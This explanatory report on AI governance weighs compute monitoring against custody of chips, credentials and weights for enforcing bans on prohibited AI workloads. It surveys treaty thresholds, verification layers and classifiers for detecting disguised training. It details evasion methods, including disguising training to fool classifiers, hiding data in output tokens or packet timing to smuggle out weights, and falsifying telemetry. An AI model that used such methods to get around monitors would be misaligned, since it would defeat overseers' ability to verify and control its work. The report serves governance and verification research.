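# Monitoring compute or taking custody of chips, credentials and weights: which better covers prohibited AI workloads?

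## What are the two approaches, and what must they cover?

Governments can forbid certain work with artificial intelligence (AI), either in domestic law or in an agreement with other states. Such a ban needs a way to catch violations or make them impossible, and proposals for doing so draw on two approaches. In compute monitoring, companies and agencies keep the computers they operate, a regulator or foreign inspector gathers evidence about what the machines are doing, and violators face legal consequences. In custody, someone else takes over the machines, their power supply, the keys that control them and the finished AI models, so the former operator can't run anything without the custodian's help. A state can use either approach to police its own companies. Rivals such as the United States and China can also use either one, though neither country would trust the other to do the policing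 alone.

### Chips, models and FLOP

Large AI systems run on AI chips, processors built to do the huge amount of simple arithmetic that such systems need. Most proposals count these chips in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second. That is three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty that much of this debate refers to. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centres and link them so that they can work on one job.

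A model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, chips run data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its output. Developers usually start with pre-training on a broad mass of data, then use post-training to sharpen particular skills. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, and does not change the weights. Since the weights are a file, anyone who copies them and has enough chips can skip the training.

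Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and signing rights that let someone start jobs on a cluster, change the chips' built-in software or decrypt the weights. The person who holds them may be on a different continent from the cluster.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) distinguish the total FLOP in a training run, which indicates roughly how capable the model may become, from FLOP per second, which measures how fast the hardware works. The total is like distance travelled, and FLOP per second is like speed. A small cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, so several proposals limit both.

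### Why rules on AI become rules on computing

Lawmakers would presumably prefer to forbid dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before training it. For this reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) limit computation instead in the MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they say they would rather limit capabilities. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that testing finished models does not solve this problem either, because testers can miss kinds of failure that they do not yet know about.

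The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five practical advantages of targeting computing: advanced AI requires it, large installations are detectable, chips can be withheld in a way that data and algorithms cannot, the quantity is measurable, and few companies control the supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

However, a fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match one that uses 27 times as much computation today. Their draft therefore lets a technical body change the limits and restricts research into more efficient training methods.

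### The workloads that a rule might forbid

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, sort the powers that an authority may need into restrictions on training, on post-training and on inference. Inference needs splitting further, because a rule may object to the purpose of the work or to the model itself. Hidden hardware also needs an entry of its own. That gives five kinds of prohibited workload:

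1. A large training run, which creates a new model with more than a set number of FLOP.
2. Further training of an existing model. This can take far less computation than the original run. By the count of Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many such models. They think it infeasible to stop people using those models but feasible to stop large modifications.
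3. Inference for automated AI research, in which copies of a model write the code and run the experiments that lead to its successor. The model may be entirely legal for other purposes.
4. Running a banned model, such as one that came out of an illegal training run or one whose abilities proved dangerous after release. Here a small amount of computation may already be a violation.
5. Work on undeclared chips. This can be any of the other four, on hardware that the authority does not know about.

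Which of these matters most depends on when the ban takes effect. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous systems already exist, limits on training matter much less and the authority has to concentrate on inference. The MIRI draft is weakest on inference. Scher and colleagues wrote it to prevent the creation of dangerous models, and they concede that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human goes further on inference, proposing both a hard cap on training computation and a limit on the rate at which an AI system may perform inference.

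### Thresholds in the main proposals

Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained draft treaty text for a worldwide cap. Later proposals differ widely on how high the cap should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that four give figures. The four are Aguirre's essay, the MIRI draft, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for a twenty-year ban on superintelligence. The chip counts in the last column for *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's essay are conversions at the H100's rated speed.

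| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s); ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
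| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s); ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The strictest ban starts at a compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues set their threshold below the 2025 state of the art to leave a margin for better algorithms. Their rule would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would also have covered existing models. MIRI estimates that about 30 models had passed that threshold as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

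The proposals also count training computation differently. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for post-training, and they treat any new training of a model older than the agreement as post-training. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre uses a single total that includes fine-tuning, data preparation and the computation of any other AI model that produced some of the data. A developer could not avoid Aguirre's cap by splitting one large run into several small ones, but an inspector would have to reconstruct the model's full training history, including the models that generated its data.

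The limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the limits on training. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. With efficient settings, someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so a low threshold leaves very little time to react when the violator is a large, known data centre.

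### From monitoring to custody

It helps to ask who can physically run the machines. For example, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips might decide to start a forbidden training run.

Under monitoring alone, a prohibited run can still start, though meters, logs or inspectors may produce evidence of it. Producing that evidence is what "verification" means in this field. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what it does. A chip can pass the first two checks while doing prohibited work. Legal enforcement adds penalties such as fines, a lost licence, prison or, between states, sanctions. These may well deter the operator, but the chips keep running unless someone obeys an order to stop them or goes in and shuts them down.

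A technical lock gives an outside authority some physical control over the chips. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip stops working unless it receives a fresh permit from the authority, even though the operator still holds the building. Verified shutdown goes further. The chips stay in place without power, and inspectors or tamper-resistant devices confirm that they remain off. In factual custody, the custodian possesses the chips, and the operator cannot use them unless the custodian acts. Destruction goes furthest, because nobody can run the chips afterwards.

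Custody in this sense must cover credentials and model weights as well as chips. Guarding the building is not enough, because the old operator could still log in from outside and run jobs on the machines. Locking up one copy of the weights also achieves little if a second copy sits on chips elsewhere.

Ownership is separate from custody. The MIRI draft requires states to consolidate scattered chips into a limited number of declared sites, but Scher and colleagues stress that governments need not own the chips. Large data centres could stay in private hands under supervision. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A government could also own a data centre without having custody of it, for example if it bought out the owner under its power to take private property for public use but left the old staff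 with all the keys.

Most proposals combine several of these arrangements, and a scheme can begin as monitoring and turn into custody when something goes wrong. In the MIRI draft, operators continue permitted work under continuous inspection, but if inspectors cannot rule out forbidden work, the chips must be shut down and stay off. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to tax collection, which can withhold money from wages in advance or recover it after an audit. Licensing chips is like withholding, while seizing them after a violation is like recovering back taxes.

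The literature leans towards monitoring. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include on-site inspectors, four include some form of kill-switch and only one, the MIRI draft, consolidates chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten keep complete shutdown as a last resort for when monitoring leaves doubt. Proposals usually treat custody this way, as a backup that makes monitoring safe to rely on, and work out its details less fully.

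### Where policy stands in late 2026

No binding international agreement limits AI training or inference. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" has become the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are looser than arms control.

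Presidents Trump and Xi then reached an understanding in November that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

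Domestic rules are firmer in places but do not amount to a ban. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a marker of "systemic risk", and developers who cross it take on extra duties. The essay *Beyond the threshold* defends this choice as a clear line. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that six leading companies signed a White House safety accord in September, but that the accord creates no enforceable federal requirements. American export controls are binding and already restrict which chips Chinese buyers may obtain, but they mainly govern who gets the hardware rather than what a lawful owner computes on it.

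### Five tests

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of any such regime into three parts: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control and finding hidden ones. These cover much of the technical problem, but they leave open what happens after someone detects a violation and how rival states would check each other's domestic enforcement. A comparison of monitoring with custody has to include those questions, and it depends on five tests.

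Recognition is the authority's ability to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Monitoring depends heavily on it. A custodian who keeps every chip switched off hardly needs it, but needs it once some chips return to useful work. Speed is the authority's ability to act within the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the moment when stopping it no longer helps. The window may last hours or months for a training run, depending on the cluster, but for stolen weights it may end as soon as a file is copied.

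Resistance means withstanding both insiders, such as an administrator with the right keys, and the host state, where the chips are located and whose police or army could enter the building. Completeness is the share of all relevant chips that the authority has located and counted, and it matters because neither approach covers a chip that nobody has found.

The last test is reconstruction time, the time a violator would need to restore usable computing capacity after the authority has sealed, moved, disabled or destroyed it. It is part of breakout time, the time between deciding to break the rules and gaining the forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their draft leaves breakout time too short because it lets AI chips remain. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them.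 They still chose to let the chips remain, to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would compensate for the shorter breakout time.

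## How does compute monitoring work, and which parts of it are remote?

Compute monitoring relies on evidence, some of which can reach a regulator from company files or over the internet. The rest comes from inspectors or from devices they have installed in the data centre. Monitoring is remote when it needs only the first kind of evidence.

How much evidence is enough depends on the "verifier", the field's term for whoever does the checking, such as a regulator, a rival government or an international agency. A national regulator may be able to trust a cloud company's records, but a rival state can't. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) plan for a case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all help their own government deceive a foreign verifier.

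### Evidence from a distance

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already record the type and number of chips each customer uses and the duration of use for billing and fraud detection. A regulator could use these records to estimate the size of a training run. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at their rated speed would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit in the MIRI draft. Real jobs reach only part of the rated speed, so the true figure would be lower.

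Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which the company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. Nobody would need to read the customer's code or data. These checks require trust in the cloud company. Each company also sees only its own machines, so it could miss a job that a customer split among several companies, and a developer with its own data centre doesn't appear in anyone else's records.

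Electricity meters measure how much power a site draws. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average draw of 150 kilowatts. A verifier can use such a reading to estimate how many chips are running and roughly how much they could compute, but not what they are computing. Climate simulations also draw a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for power-based detection. Software that combines several signals can classify workloads more accurately, at least when the operator is not hiding anything. A verifier that relies on the local utility's meter needs no access to the site but has to trust the utility.

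Location checks estimate how far a chip is from a server at a known place by timing the chip's reply. The server sends a random challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the region. An operator could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without copying the key into another device. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration on H100s in September 2025.

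Nvidia has since brought location checks into commercial use. In December 2025 it described software that customers could install to report a chip's approximate location, starting with its Blackwell generation, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*. Nvidia said that the software could only read data and that its chips had no remote kill switch. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips' locations. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, which an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts at 20.2 million.

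Besides using the remote tool, Nvidia plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there, though TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. A location check does not detect someone who logs in from abroad to a chip that is where it should be. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a separate rule on such remote access, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

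Security features inside a chip could go further and report what the chip is computing. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and a secret key lets the chip sign statements about its state, a process called attestation. Baker and colleagues describe certificates that would confirm that a chip had produced a given model from particular code and data. Confidential computing, a related feature, could let a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

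Signed reports would give the most direct view of a workload, because with every other technical instrument the verifier has to infer the computation from outside. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and know that nobody has tampered with the chip since. The reports can be sent over the internet, but someone has to check for tampering in person. Baker and colleagues call for random inspections unless the chips are fully tamper-proof. Chip security has a mixed record at best. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

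The ideal instrument for monitoring a limit on training would be a meter inside the chip that counts FLOP. H100s already contain performance counters, but these are designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years.

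### Devices inside the data centre

Devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem, since a verifier can choose a simple design, have it built separately and add it to existing machines. But someone has to install the devices and make sure the operator does not bypass them.

Sensors attached to chips or racks can log power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Baker and colleagues propose comparing these readings with the jobs the operator declares. The verifier works out how much computing those jobs need, and the sensors show roughly how much the chips did. Hidden work could show up if a declared job runs more slowly than it should, the chips draw more power than the job needs, or the detailed pattern of the readings does not match the job. Putting one sensor on each rack would be cheaper than putting one on each chip, which would take millions of devices, but it would make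 hidden work harder to detect.

Tests on real hardware have begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200, the H100's successor, taken with sensors from the engineering company Amodo Design. Some recordings include training runs hidden inside a declared inference service.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the tap can be a simple splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends part of the light down a second fibre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares two places to put taps. Taps on the cables that leave the building would capture users' requests, the model's answers, files and remote logins. This traffic is fairly light, and the taps would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. The cables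 between the chips carry far more data, including the numbers that chips exchange during training. Taps there would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's price and would probably record only random samples. Chips in the same rack often communicate over copper wires, which are harder to tap. Cankaya expects copper taps to need help from equipment vendors and at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture them.

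### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on AI can also reveal violations, either by reporting them or by contradicting each other in interviews. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and verifiers, which would make it harder for a government to silence whistleblowers.

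None of this requires new technology. Verifiers need access to staff rather than machines, although a hostile host state could block both. They also need at least one person who knows about the violation and won't, or can't, keep it secret. A government trying to hide a violation might therefore use a small, carefully vetted team. Baker and colleagues warn that as AI takes over more engineering work, violators may need fewer people.

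### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues arrange these instruments into six layers, designed for operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each layer should be able to show by itself that the declared work is real and follows the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large hidden ones exist. A cheat would therefore have to defeat all six.

| Layer | Evidence | What it could catch if other layers fail |
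|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of code, data and models | Small undeclared jobs that outside measurements would miss |
| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Undeclared jobs on chips that send false reports |
| Sensors, with recomputation | Power and other readings, plus reruns of declared jobs on trusted chips | Extra computing that neither chip reports nor network traffic reveal |
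| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by staff | Tampering with chips, taps or sensors |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Violations that nobody volunteers to report |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Hidden sites, and violations in a state that refuses to cooperate |

The layers also protect one another. For instance, a state would need help from chip engineers to put a secret flaw into a chip's design, and a design change normally needs approval from several people, each of them a potential whistleblower.

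How much safety six layers add depends on how independent they are. Three checks that each missed half of all violations would together miss one in eight if their failures were unrelated. But some failures would affect several layers at once. An undeclared data centre has no taps or sensors, and a corrupt guard could let the operator tamper with both. To deal with hidden sites, Baker and colleagues add other measures to the technical layers, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards. They also expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research has filled a long list of gaps. For now, monitoring would therefore have to rely on the layers based on people, and nobody knows how reliable those layers are.

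### One job, from network tap to recomputation

A rival state would have to check a data centre without learning its secrets, and the operator would have to be sure of this. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do it. In this 2026 working paper, written at MIRI, neither side has to trust the other's chips. An ordinary request to a chatbot shows how the system would work:

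1. The request enters the data centre through a tapped fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original. Any change to the traffic would change the hash.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so the operator can confirm that the tap leaks nothing else.
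3. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest that declares what each batch was, for example the answer to a particular request. The operator also records the model, the software and other settings.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must bring the matching data into a guarded and isolated computer room inside the data centre. If the data are missing or do not fit the hash, the operator has failed the check.
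5. At least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, reconstruct the request and run the model again. They compare the new answer with the recorded one, then check whether the rules allowed the work.
6. The computers must agree before any result leaves the room. If all is well, the result may contain nothing but the selected hashes. A mismatch leads to an investigation.

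Since the verifier already holds the hashes, the operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which jobs the verifier has picked. The verifier only needs to check a random sample of the records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in 1,000, whatever the size of the data centre.

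Suppose an operator tried to hide 0.1% of the work of 100,000 H100s. That is the output of 100 chips, which would need about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP on the MIRI draft's assumptions. If the verifier checked 3,000 records each month, the chance that all four audits missed the violation would be less than one in 100,000. This assumes that hiding the work makes one record in 1,000 false and that recomputing a false record always exposes it.

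Sampling also can't detect traffic on a cable that the verifier doesn't know about, so the system depends on a well-guarded building. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, the equipment they touch, and any radio signals or sound that could carry data out. Seals and signing keys would add some protection, but Cankaya does not expect them to withstand a capable state that can work on the devices in private.

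A failed check may not prove that anyone cheated, because a software error or a faulty memory chip could also cause a mismatch. A cheater could also pass off a violation as a fault. Cankaya argues that the two sides must agree beforehand on a procedure for telling faults from violations, but leaves its design to others.

### Results hidden in ordinary traffic

An operator might also hide the results of secret work inside traffic that passes through the tap. A computer in the data centre could send a coded message through its choice of connection numbers, or through the timing of packets, the small units in which networks send data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to block such messages. The gateway overwrites the freely chosen numbers with random ones, holds packets briefly and releases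 them on a fixed schedule, and hashes their contents. Both sides contribute to each random number, and each has to commit to its part before seeing the other's, so that neither can use the numbers to send its own messages.

The operator would have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 chips would fill at most 1,260 petabytes, even with very wasteful storage. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

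The largest remaining gap is in the model's answers. AI chips round their results, and the rounding can differ slightly when someone runs the same model again. If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator has some freedom to choose words that carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the message could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden channel would carry 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is busy serving users and the operator controls all the answers. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could close most of the gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published such software in April 2026.

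The gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the cluster, but it would not stop the computing itself. An operator could train a forbidden model and leave it on the cluster without sending anything over the outside cables. To detect this, the verifier would need sensors, or taps between the chips.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared in June 2026. The only measured result comes from a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built the most important components for links that fast, so speed may not be the main obstacle. The harder test will be whether security specialists can break a complete system.

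### What is ready in late 2026

| Instrument | Needed at the site | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Nothing | In commercial use |
| Electricity metering | Nothing for whole-site readings | Ready for rough estimates |
| Location checks | Nothing | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips |
| Reports signed by chips | Checks for tampering | Basic features on sale; secure reporting of AI workloads needs more research |
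| Sensors on chips | Devices and guards | Tests on an H200 in November 2026 |
| Network taps | Devices and guards | Stock exchanges use similar taps; the secure gateway exists only in simulation |
| Recomputation | A guarded room and trusted computers | Cankaya has exactly reproduced a small model's output; the room is still a design |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff | Usable at short notice |
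| Inspections | Inspectors | Ready, but labour-intensive |

Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, judges that the mature ones mostly suit a regulator with cooperative companies, while those a treaty would need to convince a rival state are the least developed. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on the computations in data centres but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. One scheme they outline needs purpose-built devices in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

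Spending has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware governance mechanisms.

### How far remote monitoring can go

With remote methods alone, a verifier can learn roughly where a chip is and how much electricity a site uses. Cloud records add detail if the company keeps them honestly. Strong evidence about what the chips compute comes from instruments that someone has to install or protect from tampering, which is possible only at sites the verifier knows about. Harack and colleagues expect little from checks a state carries out without the other side's cooperation, since these can reveal investments in chips and power but can't reliably show what the chips compute.

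Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight existing proposals. Four use verification technology on or beside the chips, and all four of these also include on-site inspectors. The control regime that they consider sufficient starts with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips.

Remote monitoring has mainly practical advantages. Inspectors are expensive, and periodic visits leave gaps. A few dozen servers could check the locations of a great many chips, and cloud companies already hold the records a regulator would want. Remote checks also keep outsiders away from trade secrets and military work. Remote monitoring may well be enough for a government that supervises its own cooperative companies, especially if it can send inspectors when something looks wrong.

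Remote methods may not be less intrusive between rival states. According to Business Standard, American calls for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips. The tap in Cankaya's design sends only hashes out of the building, and the operator can examine each one. A state might therefore reveal less by letting foreign guards watch its taps than by running chips that report to a foreign company.

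## Can a monitor recognise a prohibited workload while it is running?

A monitor can now usually tell training from inference, at least on a few chips, even when someone has disguised the training. That isn't enough to enforce a ban, because much of the work on AI chips would stay legal. The verifier must also work out whether a training run exceeds the limit, and whether an ordinary-looking job has a forbidden purpose, such as automated AI research. Physical signals are less useful for judging the size of a run, and they hardly help at all in judging a job's purpose.

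### What training looks like from outside

Training and inference both run data through the model, a step called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it.

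The weight update during training is easy to spot in a detailed power recording because the chip's power draw dips briefly. The dip occurs because the update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this step distinguishes training more clearly than anything else.

The chips in a large training run also work in a regular cycle, computing together and then exchanging results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, which makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall at the same rate. Inference has no regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them.

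Network traffic can also help a monitor distinguish training a model from serving one. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a large training run should keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges messages with users over the internet all day.

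### Where the difference blurs

These descriptions fit a big pre-training run and a simple chatbot. Many jobs fall somewhere in between.

Inference has two phases. While processing a user's prompt, the chip does a lot of arithmetic at once, much as it does in training. While generating the answer, the chip is limited mainly by memory speed. A service that processes long documents and produces short replies may therefore look more like training than an ordinary chatbot does.

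Further training can use very little compute. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, so each update is short and leaves less for a monitor to detect. An operator can also run LoRA training alongside a normal inference service.

Reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, mixes training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The attempts are inference, and they can take up much of the computing time. None of the 2026 experiments described below lists reinforcement learning among its training runs, so it is unknown how well their methods would detect it.

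Large inference services can also produce heavy traffic between chips, because big models don't fit on one chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider it difficult to classify jobs from outside signals such as power use when a well-resourced state is trying to hide them. Traffic inside a server may not help much either, since they note that both training and inference benefit from splitting work among neighbouring chips.

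### What the experiments found

Here, a classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories. Much of the early optimism about classification rests on one reported figure, 95% accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model. Ansari gives this figure in the April 2026 taxonomy of hardware mechanisms, citing Heim and colleagues, who in turn cite *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022).

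In the original study, Weiss and colleagues tried to identify the type of neural network in each of 3,430 labelled jobs from a supercomputer at MIT. The jobs came from a collection that Tang, Chen and colleagues had released in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) to help computer centres use their machines more efficiently. The collection covered ten families of neural network in 26 variants, and nobody had tried to disguise the jobs. Every labelled job was a training job, so testing a classifier on this collection could not show whether it distinguished training from inference.

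Heim and colleagues warned that the figure might not hold in real data centres. The researchers had generated most of the data themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Four papers have systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion since April, when Ansari fairly wrote that nobody had. In June, Rahman and Tajdari published results from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier.

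Their results depend a lot on whether a disguise was among the classifier's examples. The classifier caught every disguise that was. When they left one family of disguises out of the examples and tested the classifier on it, detection averaged 92%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases. They had designed those cases with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, which they had used to evade that version up to 94% of the time. A regulator would therefore have to guard its classifier closely and expect to update it often.

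Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because communication between the chips helped reveal it. This is encouraging because prohibited runs will usually need many chips, but the largest machines in the study had only eight. The results also assume that the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could report false ones, so the method needs protected hardware that doesn't yet exist in a form rival states would trust.

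Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They tested four ways of disguising training. Their classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even though its training data did not include the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, LoRA mixed with inference, only 48% to 88% of the time until the researchers added a rule to detect the brief dip during the update. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator who used them would need more chips or more time.

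Each probe has to sit beside a chip, so a large site would need many of them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore asked whether one meter could be enough for a whole site. They simulated the site's power draw and built a detector that follows the rhythm of training even when it speeds up or slows down. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second. The best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a small real test, training with this disguise also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

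These figures come from simulated data in which training took up at least a fifth of the AI computing power behind the meter. The detector might miss a smaller hidden job amid the noise at a busy site. It recognises a regular cycle, whatever causes it, so other jobs with a similar cycle would also set it off.

| Study | Data | What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy or detection | Hardest disguise |
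|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | 3,430 training jobs | Types of neural network | Over 95% | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs of 162 workloads | Training from everything else | 98.2%, with 3.1% false alarms | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings; 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the extra rule |
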